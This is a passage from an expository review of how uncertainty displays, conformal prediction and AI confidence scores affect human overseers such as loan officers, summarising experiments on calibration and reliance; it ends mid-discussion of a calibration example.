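A range can be wide for two reasons. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an aunt who sells rural homes and has to price a luxury home in the city. Part of her uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from her lack of experience with such homes. An AI system has this kind of uncertainty when its training data contain too few similar cases or when the model is too simple. The rest of her uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from differences in price between similar homes, which even an expert on city homes could not fully predict.

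More training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they do not reduce aleatoric uncertainty if the model uses the same facts about each case. Giving the model a new relevant fact about each case may reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because some of what looks like chance is the effect of something the model was never given. But a model that uses more facts generally needs more examples to learn from, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise.

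The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses from a reviewer. If an applicant is a deep-sea diver and the training data contained almost no divers, the officer should give the output less weight and rely more on his own knowledge, or ask a colleague who has handled similar cases. If she is a freelance designer, the model may have learned from thousands of designers and still give a wide range because their incomes vary. The officer should then look for information the model did not have, such as a signed contract for next year's work, since rereading the fields it has already processed would not help. If he finds none, he could choose a decision that works across most of the range, such as a smaller loan.

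A single range or score cannot show an overseer whether the uncertainty comes from insufficient data or from chance. Engineers can try to separate the two by training several models on the same task. If the models disagree, the data have not settled the answer. If they agree on a wide spread of outcomes, chance is the more likely cause. Marusich and colleagues note that researchers strongly dispute whether such groups of models give good estimates of uncertainty.

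Overseers may not use the distinction between kinds of uncertainty even when they know it. Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 80 people each, who estimated house prices, saw a range from a simulated AI and could then revise their estimates. All had passed a test on the kinds of uncertainty they would see. They relied less on the AI as its uncertainty grew, but the kind of uncertainty made no significant difference.

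In the first experiment, that was not a mistake. The researchers had moved the AI's predictions away from the true prices by an amount that depended only on the width of the range, not on the kind of uncertainty named in the label. Participants also saw only four facts about each house and could not look up more. The distinction between kinds of uncertainty should matter more to an officer who can phone the applicant for more information.

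### How conformal prediction builds a range

The ±197 in the bank's example relied on a bell curve. A machine-learning model's errors may not follow one, and its own estimate of its uncertainty may be poor. Conformal prediction avoids both problems by measuring the model's errors on past cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version. It has four steps, shown here with 99 past cases and a target of 90%.

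1. Collect 99 past cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training.
2. Run the model on each case and record the absolute error, which is the size of the error regardless of direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 165 euros.
4. For a new applicant, add 165 to the model's prediction and subtract 165 from it. If the prediction is 500, the range runs from 335 to 665.

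Nobody knows the model's error for the new applicant. But if she resembles the past customers, her error is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all 100 errors, including hers. In 90 of those positions, her error is no larger than the 90th smallest past error and the range contains her true figure, so the probability that it does is 90%.

With n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the rule is to use the kth smallest past error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 99 cases and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With eight cases and the same α, k is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so no finite range would have the guarantee.

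The method also works for labels. Suppose a model gives probabilities for whether a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default. For each past case, the bank takes the probability the model gave to the actual outcome and subtracts it from 1. The result is large when the model was badly wrong. The bank sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.8. For a new applicant, the bank keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

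If the model gives her 55% for on time, 35% for late and 10% for default, the officer sees the set "on time or late". For an applicant with 92%, 6% and 2%, the officer sees only "on time". A set with more labels means that the model's prediction is less certain.

The range of ±165, by contrast, has the same width for everyone, so the officer cannot use it to decide which files to open. Angelopoulos and Bates describe ways to vary the width by case. In one, a second model estimates how large the first model's error is likely to be on each case, and the bank divides each past error by that estimate before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, an applicant with an estimated error of 60 euros gets a range of ±90, and one with an estimated error of 200 gets ±300.

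### What the guarantee covers

The probability that a new case's true value falls within its range is at least 1 − α, whatever model the bank uses. But a bad model may produce ranges that are too wide to be useful or that don't distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as past ones. If the bank starts lending in another country, or a recession begins, past errors may be smaller than new ones, and the ranges would then contain the truth less often than promised. The officer would see no sign of this, because the ranges would look as precise as before.

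The 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases the bank might have collected, so the true rate with any one set will be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that it typically lies between 88% and 92% with 1,000 past cases. By the same formula, 99 cases would usually give a rate between about 84% and 95%.

The guarantee is weakest for individuals and minorities. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the ranges always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, they still contain it 90% of the time overall. If group B were the self-employed, a bank could truthfully advertise 90% ranges that were wrong for every self-employed applicant.

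A bank can avoid this failure by running the procedure separately for each group, if it has enough past cases from each. But people belong to many groups at once, and no method can guarantee 90% for every kind of person without further assumptions. The officer therefore should not assume that a 90% range has a 90% chance of being right for a particular applicant.

Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend checking separately how often small sets and large sets contain the truth. If the officer skips files with narrow ranges, he needs to know that those ranges are right about 90% of the time, and he can't learn that from the overall average.

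### How a rational overseer would use a range

Suppose the AI predicts that a shopkeeper will need 20 months to repay a loan. The officer, who has visited her shop, estimates 26 months. His errors have a standard deviation of 4 months. If his errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives more weight to whichever estimate is more precise:

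weight on the AI = officer's SD² ÷ (AI's SD² + officer's SD²)

If the AI's standard deviation is 2 months, its weight is 16 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.8, and the best estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 26 = 21.2 months. If the standard deviation is 8 months, the weight falls to 16 ÷ (64 + 16) = 0.2, and the best estimate is 24.8 months. The AI's prediction is 20 months in both cases, so the officer needs some indication of its precision to know which estimate to give.

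How much a displayed range helps depends on how much the AI's precision varies between files. Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on half of the files and 8 on the other half. An officer who cannot tell the two halves apart does best by giving the AI a weight of 0.32 every time, which leaves him with an average squared error of 10.9. If he can tell them apart and adjusts the weight, the error falls by about a quarter, to 8.0. If the AI were equally precise on every file, he could learn the right weight once and would not need a range on each screen.

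Even a correct prediction interval is not quite the right input for this formula, because it includes chance events, such as roadworks outside the shop, that would upset the officer's estimate just as much. Those shared errors should not affect the weights. If they have a standard deviation of 6 months, including them raises the AI's total standard deviation from 2 months to about 6.3 and the officer's from 4 to about 7.2. With those totals, the officer would settle on 22.6 months instead of 21.2, giving the AI too little weight because the outcome is hard for anyone to predict.

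The formula also assumes that a standard deviation describes the uncertainty well. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a price of $20,000 for a car but puts nearly all the probability on two prices, $17,000 and $23,000. It would make little sense for the owner to combine the $20,000 with her own estimate. She would do better to find out which of the two prices applies to her car, but she would not know to do that from a plain range of $17,000 to $23,000.

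A range helps much less when the AI already knows everything the reviewer knows. His estimate then tends to repeat the AI's errors and add some of his own. In the extreme case, where his error is the AI's error plus independent noise, he should give his own estimate no weight and answer with the AI's estimate of 20 months, whether the AI's standard deviation is 2 or 8.

The Swiss participants who adjusted predictions of mathematics scores were close to this position. They could have used ranges to identify which predictions were weak, but not to decide whether to move those predictions up or down. A range can still help such a reviewer decide whether to ask for more documents or offer a smaller loan, even though it doesn't give him a better prediction.

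### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A language model's answer is text, so it does not come with a confidence interval. Engineers can estimate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each word or word fragment, but companies often do not give customers access to these. Engineers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, which takes more computation because the model has to run each time.

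The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is only more text. On this view, the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

For an agent, the useful number may be its chance of completing a whole task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), researchers gave each model only the instructions for a task, asked it five times for a probability of success, and averaged the answers. They then compared that average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

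A model's stated confidence is informative, but it is usually too high. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, whose stated confidence averaged 88% while their answers were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

One of their tests resembles the problem of displaying a range. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models stated an average probability of 34%, but the true figure was under 10%. Over all the ranges, models trained to reason step by step did much better than the others. Their average stated probability was 53.5%, against a true average of 54.2%, while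 the other models averaged 66.5%, against a true average of 52.8%.

Newer models vary a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models, was the worst at 0.367.

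The same family of models can also be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in research mathematics that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself an average 62% chance of success but settled about 10% of them. Choosing problems by their high estimates tends to exaggerate overconfidence, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

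Document work is closer to what a loan officer reviews. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had AI agents answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents, with the relevant files placed among irrelevant ones. The table shows results for two of the six models he tested.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
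| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 93.5 | 89% |
| | 80–89 | 26 | 85.4 | 65% |
| | 60–79 | 5 | 72.0 | 100% |
| | 0–59 | 6 | 42.5 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98.4 | 81% |
| | 80–89 | 3 | 86.0 | 33% |
| | 60–79 | 2 | 75.0 | 0% |

An overseer who checked every Fable 5 answer with a confidence below 90 would read 37 answers and find 14 of the 23 wrong ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same rule would have the overseer read 5 answers and find 4 of the 26 wrong ones. The automatic marking rejected some correct answers because of how the models wrote them, so the true accuracy was probably higher. After a provisional re-marking, Sánchez still found many wrong answers with high confidence across all six models.

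Other evidence suggests that a stated confidence score sometimes depends more on which model gave it than on whether the answer is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a text by its author's age, and five of them were no more confident, or were less confident, when they were right than when they were wrong. Average confidence still differed widely and consistently between models. The paper also cites work by Xie and colleagues that traces overconfidence to training that rewards a model for its answers. Models trained only to imitate examples tend to be better calibrated.

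An organisation can correct a model's scores without changing the model if it has enough cases of its own with known answers. It can use conformal prediction or temperature scaling, which makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. But neither method helps much when the scores hardly vary. If a model reports about 98% on nearly every file and is right 81% of the time, recalibration would change nearly every score to about 81%. The scores would then be accurate on average, but the officer still would not know which files to open. He would need a signal that varies more from file to file, such as how often the model changes its answer when asked the same question again.

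## Do people decide better when they see a range instead of a single prediction?

In theory, an overseer who sees a range should follow the AI's prediction closely when the range is narrow and rely more on their own judgement when it is wide. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people do this, partly because researchers have measured different things. Many looked only at how closely people followed the prediction, fewer checked whether the final answers were right, and the fewest tested whether people caught the system's errors.

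### Forecasts and frozen roads

The most encouraging evidence comes from weather forecasts. Suppose a road manager can salt the roads for 1,000 euros, and a night of ice on unsalted roads costs 5,000 euros in accidents. She should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 20%, because 20% of 5,000 is 1,000. The predicted low is 2°C. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the chance of frost is about 9% and she can leave the roads alone. If the standard deviation is 4 degrees, the chance is about 31% and she should salt. The predicted low is the same in both cases, so she also needs to know how uncertain the forecast is.

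Ordinary people can make better decisions when they see how uncertain a forecast is. McGrath and colleagues describe an experiment by Roulston and colleagues in which people played a game about when to salt roads. Participants who saw error bars around the forecast made more money than those who saw only the forecast, and adding explicit probabilities did not help them further. In another road-salting task, by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people who saw the probability of freezing decided better than people who saw only the predicted temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. In a farming game by Greis and colleagues, players earned more when they saw how uncertain the weather forecast was, and did best with a simpler display than the full distribution.

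These experiments measured the quality of decisions, so they are stronger evidence than studies of how often people agree with the AI. But the players only had to decide how to act on the forecast, not whether it was wrong. A loan officer does the same when he uses a wide range to justify a smaller loan. To accept or reject the model's answer, he also needs his own view of the case.

### A display that makes people agree more

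McGrath and colleagues asked 190 people to estimate monthly rents for apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants practised on three apartments and learned the true rents. For each of seven more, they made an estimate from the apartment's size and number of bedrooms, saw a model's prediction, and could revise their estimate. The study collected 1,330 responses.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the prediction alone or with one of four curves showing how likely each rent was. One curve was narrow, with a standard deviation of $80. The other three were a wide bell curve, a lopsided curve, and a curve with two peaks, each with a standard deviation of $250.

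The final estimates of people who saw a curve were, on average, $49 closer to the prediction than those of people who saw none. Estimates were closest with the narrow curve, but the wide and two-peaked curves also produced closer estimates than no curve. However, people who saw curves did not revise their estimates significantly more than people who didn't, so chance differences in their first estimates may explain part of the gap.

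In this study, even displays of high uncertainty were associated with closer agreement with the model. This is a warning for oversight, because a bank might add ranges hoping to make its officers more critical. In an early draft based on 95 participants, McGrath and colleagues called uncertainty "an effective tool for persuading humans to agree" with a model. In the final version, they wrote instead that such displays may be useful but need caution.

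Agreeing more was not necessarily a mistake, though. On the practice apartments, the model's predictions were off by $84, $40 and $510, a typical error (root mean square) of about $300. Someone who had seen those errors could reasonably find a standard deviation of $250 reassuring. People who see no range have to guess how far off the model might be, and they may guess too high.

The narrow curve is harder to defend, because a miss of $510 is more than six times its standard deviation and should almost never happen if the curve is right. This curve produced the closest agreement even though it did not reflect the model's real precision. The researchers had drawn the curves by hand to compare different shapes.

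The two-peaked curve gave very little probability to the model's own prediction, which was the average of the two peaks. The researchers had told participants that their bonus depended on average distance from the true rent, and by that measure moving towards the middle was no worse than guessing either peak. If the rent is equally likely to be $2,250 or $2,750, a guess of $2,500 is always wrong by $250. A guess at either peak is right half the time and wrong by $500 the other half, so it also misses by $250 on average. But a reviewer who has to choose between two plans, each suited to one of the peaks, would gain nothing from a compromise that suits neither.

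The experiment cannot show whether the displays improved anyone's estimates, because McGrath and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the model's predictions rather than from true rents. They also used those predictions in place of true rents when paying bonuses.

### Twelve studies of advice with an interval

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons tested whether adding an interval to a prediction affects how much people follow it. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants. In ten studies, participants predicted the results of American basketball, baseball or football games. In the other two, they predicted the number of deaths from COVID-19 by a given date and survey respondents' preferences. Participants made their own prediction, then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, and others saw the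 same guess with an interval. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions.

In most of the studies, participants then chose which of the two predictions to submit. The table shows how often they chose the advice in three of these studies.

| Task | Source of advice | Best guess only | With an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games | Model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Hits in baseball games, with random advice | Human adviser | 31.1% | 35.4% |
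| Survey answers, 75% interval | Human adviser | 34.8% | 40.6% |
| Survey answers, 95% interval | Human adviser | 34.8% | 40.8% |

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when they saw the interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the sports studies, the difference was usually about 3 percentage points. That is small, but it contradicts the common belief that admitting uncertainty makes an adviser less persuasive.

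Where the advice was good, the extra agreement was probably an improvement, because participants were relying on the model too little. They usually submitted their own predictions even though the model's were closer to the results. In the baseball study with random advice, participants' own predictions were better than the advice, but the interval still made them choose the advice more often.

Half of the people in that study first saw the adviser's past predictions next to the actual results. This made them follow the advice less overall but did not significantly change the effect of the interval. Another baseball study randomly gave people either good or random advice from a model. They followed the good advice about 8 points more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The interval had about the same effect for both kinds of advice, so it did not help people distinguish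 them.

People followed the survey advice equally often with a 75% interval and a 95% interval. The 95% interval is wider because it has to contain the answer more often. In one example, the adviser guessed that 56 of 100 people preferred politics to sports, with a 75% interval from 50 to 62. The usual margin-of-error formula would give a 95% interval of about 46 to 66 for the same guess. Both intervals describe the same uncertainty, so a careful reader should give the advice the same weight either way, and the result doesn't show that people ignore width.

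### Following more, or following selectively

Final decisions improve little when reviewers agree with an AI more often on all cases, but they can improve a lot when reviewers agree more often only where the AI is likely to be right. Suppose a bank has 500 files with narrow ranges, on which the AI is right 96% of the time, and 500 with wide ranges, on which it is right 64% of the time. An officer working alone is right on 75% of each group. At first he uses the AI's answer on half of the files and his own on the rest, and he can't tell which answer is right on a particular file.

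| How often he uses the AI's answer | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% of all files | 775 |
| 60% of all files | 780 |
| 70% with narrow ranges, 30% with wide ones | 807 |

The bank gains 5 correct decisions in the second row, where the range has only made the AI more persuasive. It gains 32 in the third row, even though the officer agrees with the AI exactly as often as he did at the start.

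The officer can be selective only if the ranges differ from file to file and he notices. McGrath and colleagues showed each person the same type of curve throughout, and the football intervals always extended 15 points either side of the guess. A participant who saw the same width every time could learn roughly how good the model was, but not when to doubt it. These designs test whether people find a prediction with a range more convincing, but provide much less evidence about whether people would use a range to pick out the weak predictions.

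### When the width varies

Holstein and colleagues varied the width of the range in house-price experiments that compared two kinds of uncertainty. In the first experiment, the AI's stated uncertainty ran from 3% to 90%, and each person saw a selection of 12 houses. The researchers measured how much weight people put on the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the second experiment, participants relied less on the AI as uncertainty grew. Some saw separate labels for the two kinds of uncertainty. They gave the AI's prediction an average weight of 0.88 when both labels read "very low" and 0.18 when both read "very high". With both at "very high", at least half of them did not move towards the AI's prediction at all.

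People were right to rely less on wide ranges, at least in the first experiment, where a prediction with a stated uncertainty of 60% was off by 45%. However, Holstein and colleagues analysed reliance rather than final accuracy, and neither experiment included a group that saw a prediction without a range. The results show that people distinguish wide ranges from narrow ones, but not whether seeing a range helps them price houses better.

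Showing the two kinds of uncertainty separately did not change how much people relied on the advice on average. In an exploratory analysis, though, people who saw them separately rejected the advice outright more often when uncertainty was high. Holstein and colleagues take this as a sign of more critical evaluation, but two separate warnings may just put people off more than one range does.

People also did not use the ranges as they should according to the theory. If a person's first estimate fell outside the AI's range, they moved most of the way towards the AI when the range was narrow and less when it was wide. If the estimate fell inside, they gave the advice a weight of only about 0.3, and the width made little difference. They seem to have treated any answer within the range as acceptable.

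Gaertig and Simmons had similarly suggested that people may use an interval to check whether their own estimate is reasonable, and feel pressure to give it up when it lies outside. This could explain why the same display makes some people agree more while others keep their original estimates.

Checking whether an estimate falls inside the AI's range can mislead a reviewer whether the range is narrow or wide. In the earlier loan example, the AI predicted that a shopkeeper would need 20 months to repay, with a standard deviation of 2 months and a 95% range of about 16 to 24. An officer whose own errors have a standard deviation of 4 months estimates 23. He may keep his estimate because it is inside the range, but the best combination of the two is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 23, or 20.6 months. If the AI's standard deviation were 8 months, its range would run from about 4 to 36 and contain almost any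 estimate he might make, so the display would reassure him most when the AI's prediction was least precise.

How visible the uncertainty is may also matter. McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Müller on forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. People followed the forecast less when the display made its uncertainty more noticeable. This seems to contradict the rent experiment, but people may take a faint band around a line as a sign of competence and find the doubt harder to overlook when they see many overlapping possible futures.

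### Do the final answers improve?

Marusich and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They gave people descriptions of individuals from three public datasets and asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether a student would pass a class or whether someone was a good credit risk. Each person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right on 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset.

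In the first experiment, 445 people saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a display of its uncertainty. The prediction alone greatly improved accuracy. Adding the uncertainty improved it further, a smaller gain that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy better, and they took no longer to answer.

The first experiment showed people a single probability, although its result is often taken as support for showing ranges. Only the second experiment used ranges. Its 600 participants saw either a single probability or a distribution, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a set of dots. Neither the type of information nor the way it was drawn made a significant difference. The second experiment had no group that saw predictions alone, so the case for ranges depends on combining the two experiments. A single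 probability helped a little in the first, and a range did about as well as a single probability in the second.

Marusich and colleagues checked their uncertainty estimates against the correct answers beforehand, which a bank could not do. They acknowledge that lower-quality estimates might not help at all.

The improvement may have come from people copying the AI more often rather than catching more of its errors. Almost everyone was less accurate than the AI, so copying it more would have raised their scores. In the first experiment, 2 of 150 people beat the AI when they saw only its predictions, and 7 of 148 did when they also saw its uncertainty. That difference may reflect some real error-catching, but it is too small to be conclusive. The paper reports overall accuracy, not how people did on right and wrong predictions separately. A bank would need those separate figures, because if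 a loan officer's accuracy rises only because he agrees with the AI more often, the bank could do better still by using the AI's predictions alone.

### Sets of possible answers

Unlike a range, a set of labels from conformal prediction offers specific alternatives that a reviewer can compare with the case.

The blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024) describes an experiment from its writer's own laboratory in which people labelled images with help from a computer-vision model. Some images resembled the model's training data, and its predictions for them were highly accurate. Others differed from that data. The researchers measured how often people chose the right label and how far their answers were from it.

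In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that on easy images, people shown prediction sets did no better, and sometimes did worse, than people shown the model's best guess or a fixed number of its top guesses. On unfamiliar images, the sets helped somewhat, especially when they were short.

This makes sense if a set helps mainly by keeping the right label in view. Extra labels only give people more wrong options when the model's first guess is nearly always right. But if the first guess is often wrong, the right label may still be further down the list, and a person can recognise it there if the list is short enough to read. However, the guarantee behind the sets no longer holds for unfamiliar images, which are also where the sets help most, so an organisation would be relying on them where it had the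 least assurance that they contained the right label.

Jesse Cresswell and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), a preregistered randomised trial. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size that contained the right answer equally often. The benefit therefore presumably came from the varying size of the conformal sets, which gave people short lists for easy cases and longer ones for hard cases. A range has the same advantage when its width changes from file to file.

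In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez studied 2,751 people using systems that either required them to choose a label from the prediction set or also let them choose one outside it. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate. Those who could choose outside it evidently did so too often when the set contained the correct label.

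Restricting reviewers to the labels in the set raises average accuracy, but it is a concern for oversight because they can't correct the system when the set leaves out the right label. Even a reviewer with a document that proves the answer has no way to enter it. If the set contains the right label 90% of the time, and the reviewer picks it in 90% of those cases, he is right 81% of the time. His accuracy can't exceed 90%, however much he knows. If coverage drops to 60% on unfamiliar cases, his maximum accuracy on those cases drops to 60% too.

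All three image or label experiments measured final accuracy, so they avoid the main weakness of the studies of agreement. Their findings apply best when there are many possible labels, as in some kinds of medical diagnosis. When the only options are "approve" and "decline", a set containing both shows the officer that the prediction is uncertain. This helps in choosing files to review but doesn't narrow the options.

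### What shift planners made of a 95% range

Most of these participants were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) worked with nurses and hospital shift planners. Their prototype forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent over the next 30 days, with 95% prediction intervals. Participants tried several versions while thinking aloud and wearing eye-tracking glasses.

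The planners often misunderstood the intervals, and the displayed uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions. Officers at a bank that followed statistical advice and replaced confidence intervals with prediction intervals could therefore still misread them and need an explanation. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, a 2020 review, had already noted that researchers poorly understood how people perceive error bars and other displays of numerical uncertainty.

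Lower confidence can be an appropriate response to a range. A planner who was sure that six nurses would be enough should feel less sure when she sees that the ward might need anywhere from five to nine. It is a problem if she feels less sure for the wrong reason, such as thinking the range means the software is broken, or if she has no way to act on her doubt. If she understands the range, she could put a nurse on call. The researchers made the intervals by hand to suit the study's tasks, so the planners' reactions show how people read such displays, but not how well a working system's intervals would serve them.

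A small qualitative study by Prabhudesai and colleagues had more encouraging results. As Rollwagen and colleagues describe it, 17 people without special training made decisions about house prices with different kinds of support. Seeing the model's uncertainty prompted them to reason more deliberately, which reduced over-reliance. However, understanding a range takes effort, and overseers often have little to spare. McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which intervals increased trust only when mental workload was low. An officer with forty files waiting may therefore respond to a range quite differently from a study volunteer with seven apartments to consider.

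### Incentives, feedback and independent knowledge

Differences in how participants were paid help explain why ranges seem to improve decisions more in the weather games than in the estimation tasks. In the salting example, a wider range can change the best action even if the manager has no opinion about the weather, because frost on an unsalted road costs more than the salt. Someone paid to guess a rent as closely as possible has less use for a range, because its width matters only if she has her own estimate to weigh against the model's. A bank that loses far more on a bad loan than on a rejected customer is more like the road manager, provided its officers have options besides approving or rejecting the loan.

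Financial incentives alone did not make people use advice well. Participants in the sports studies lost earnings by preferring their own predictions to better ones, and seeing an interval reduced this tendency only slightly. Feedback might help more. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, so participants could learn what a low probability meant in practice. McGrath and colleagues gave no feedback after the three practice apartments. In a bus-catching game that McGrath and colleagues describe, people improved with experience whichever display of uncertainty they used. None of these experiments isolated the effect of feedback, but loan officers may wait years for it, so they would probably benefit less than the game players did.

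The biggest difference between the experiment and real review may be what the person knows. Marusich and colleagues gave people and the AI the same information, and suggest that this is why so few people outperformed the AI. A loan officer may also have information the AI lacks, such as a letter from the applicant's employer.

In the rent experiment, 69 of the 190 participants had lived in or near Cambridge, so they had some knowledge of their own. Their first estimates were closer to the model's than other participants' were, and they revised them less. By the end, their estimates were about as close to the model's as everyone else's. Because the study did not compare answers with real rents, we cannot tell whether the former residents gave up something they knew about the local market or corrected a mistake.

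Experience with machine learning seemed to matter more for how people read the curves. The 52 participants with a strong background in it moved much further towards the model's prediction when the curve was narrow than when it was wide, lopsided or two-peaked. Those with less experience showed no clear pattern. Only 9 of the 52 saw the narrow curve, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, the people who can use a range selectively may be those who build such models, rather than the people banks usually ask to review loans.

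## When does a confidence score mislead the overseer?

A confidence score looks easier to use than a range because the loan officer can accept answers with high scores and look harder at answers with low ones. People do roughly that, but their decisions improve only under certain conditions, and the score doesn't show whether those conditions hold.

### Better-placed trust, but no better decisions

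An early experiment at IBM showed the problem. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants made their own prediction for each of 40 cases, then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

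Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. But the final predictions were no more accurate with scores than without.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. Participants on their own were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of its confidence. Trusting the AI more when its confidence was high changed few answers, because the two rarely disagreed on those cases. When its confidence was low, participants' own answers were still less likely to be right than the AI's.

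A low confidence score is a reason to override the system only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on low-scoring files. Suppose the system is right on 55% of these files. A reviewer who is right on 52% of them would make 3 more errors per 100 files by using their own judgement instead, while one who is right on 70% would make 15 fewer.

The researchers also gave some participants a fact that the model lacked, the person's marital status. This did not significantly change the scores' effect on participants' accuracy. But the model was almost as accurate without that fact (83% instead of 84%), so knowing it gave people little advantage. A letter from an applicant's employer might give an officer a much larger advantage.

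### Labels that match the answer and labels that don't

The IBM model's scores were well calibrated. In the 2026 conference paper *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles.

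On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the correctness of the advice, either high for right advice or low for wrong advice. On seven, the labels were reversed. The other five had a medium label.

| | Label matched | Label did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice (odds ratio) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
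| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice (odds ratio) | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Here, an odds ratio above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the correct response in the same situation. Misleading labels increased both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the effect on under-reliance was much larger. When correct advice was labelled as low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it.

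The 20-point gain is probably more than a calibrated score could achieve. Here "calibrated" meant that the label matched the correctness of each individual answer, so following the label was always the right choice on those eight puzzles. A genuinely calibrated system is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

Every participant also saw both kinds of label, in the same order and on different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. The experiment is best read as evidence that people follow a confidence label whether or not the label is accurate. Participants had little chance to learn otherwise, because a high or low label matched the advice only 8 times out of 15.

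### How a calibrated score can still mislead

A reviewer may be unable to use even a perfectly calibrated score well. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that the score also has to fit with the reviewer's own confidence.

Suppose the score is the probability that an applicant will repay, and the officer forms a view of each file before seeing the score. The table shows what happened to 200 past applicants.

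| AI's score | Officer's first view | Applicants | Repaid | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| 60% | Hopeful | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | Hopeful | 80 | 72 | 90% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 applicants with a score of 60% repaid and 80 of the 100 with a score of 80% did. The officer's views are informative too. Yet among the applicants he doubts, those with a score of 80% repay less often than those with a score of 60%. Perhaps his doubts about the 60% applicants concern weaknesses already reflected in their scores, while he doubts an 80% applicant only when he has found a serious problem that the model missed.

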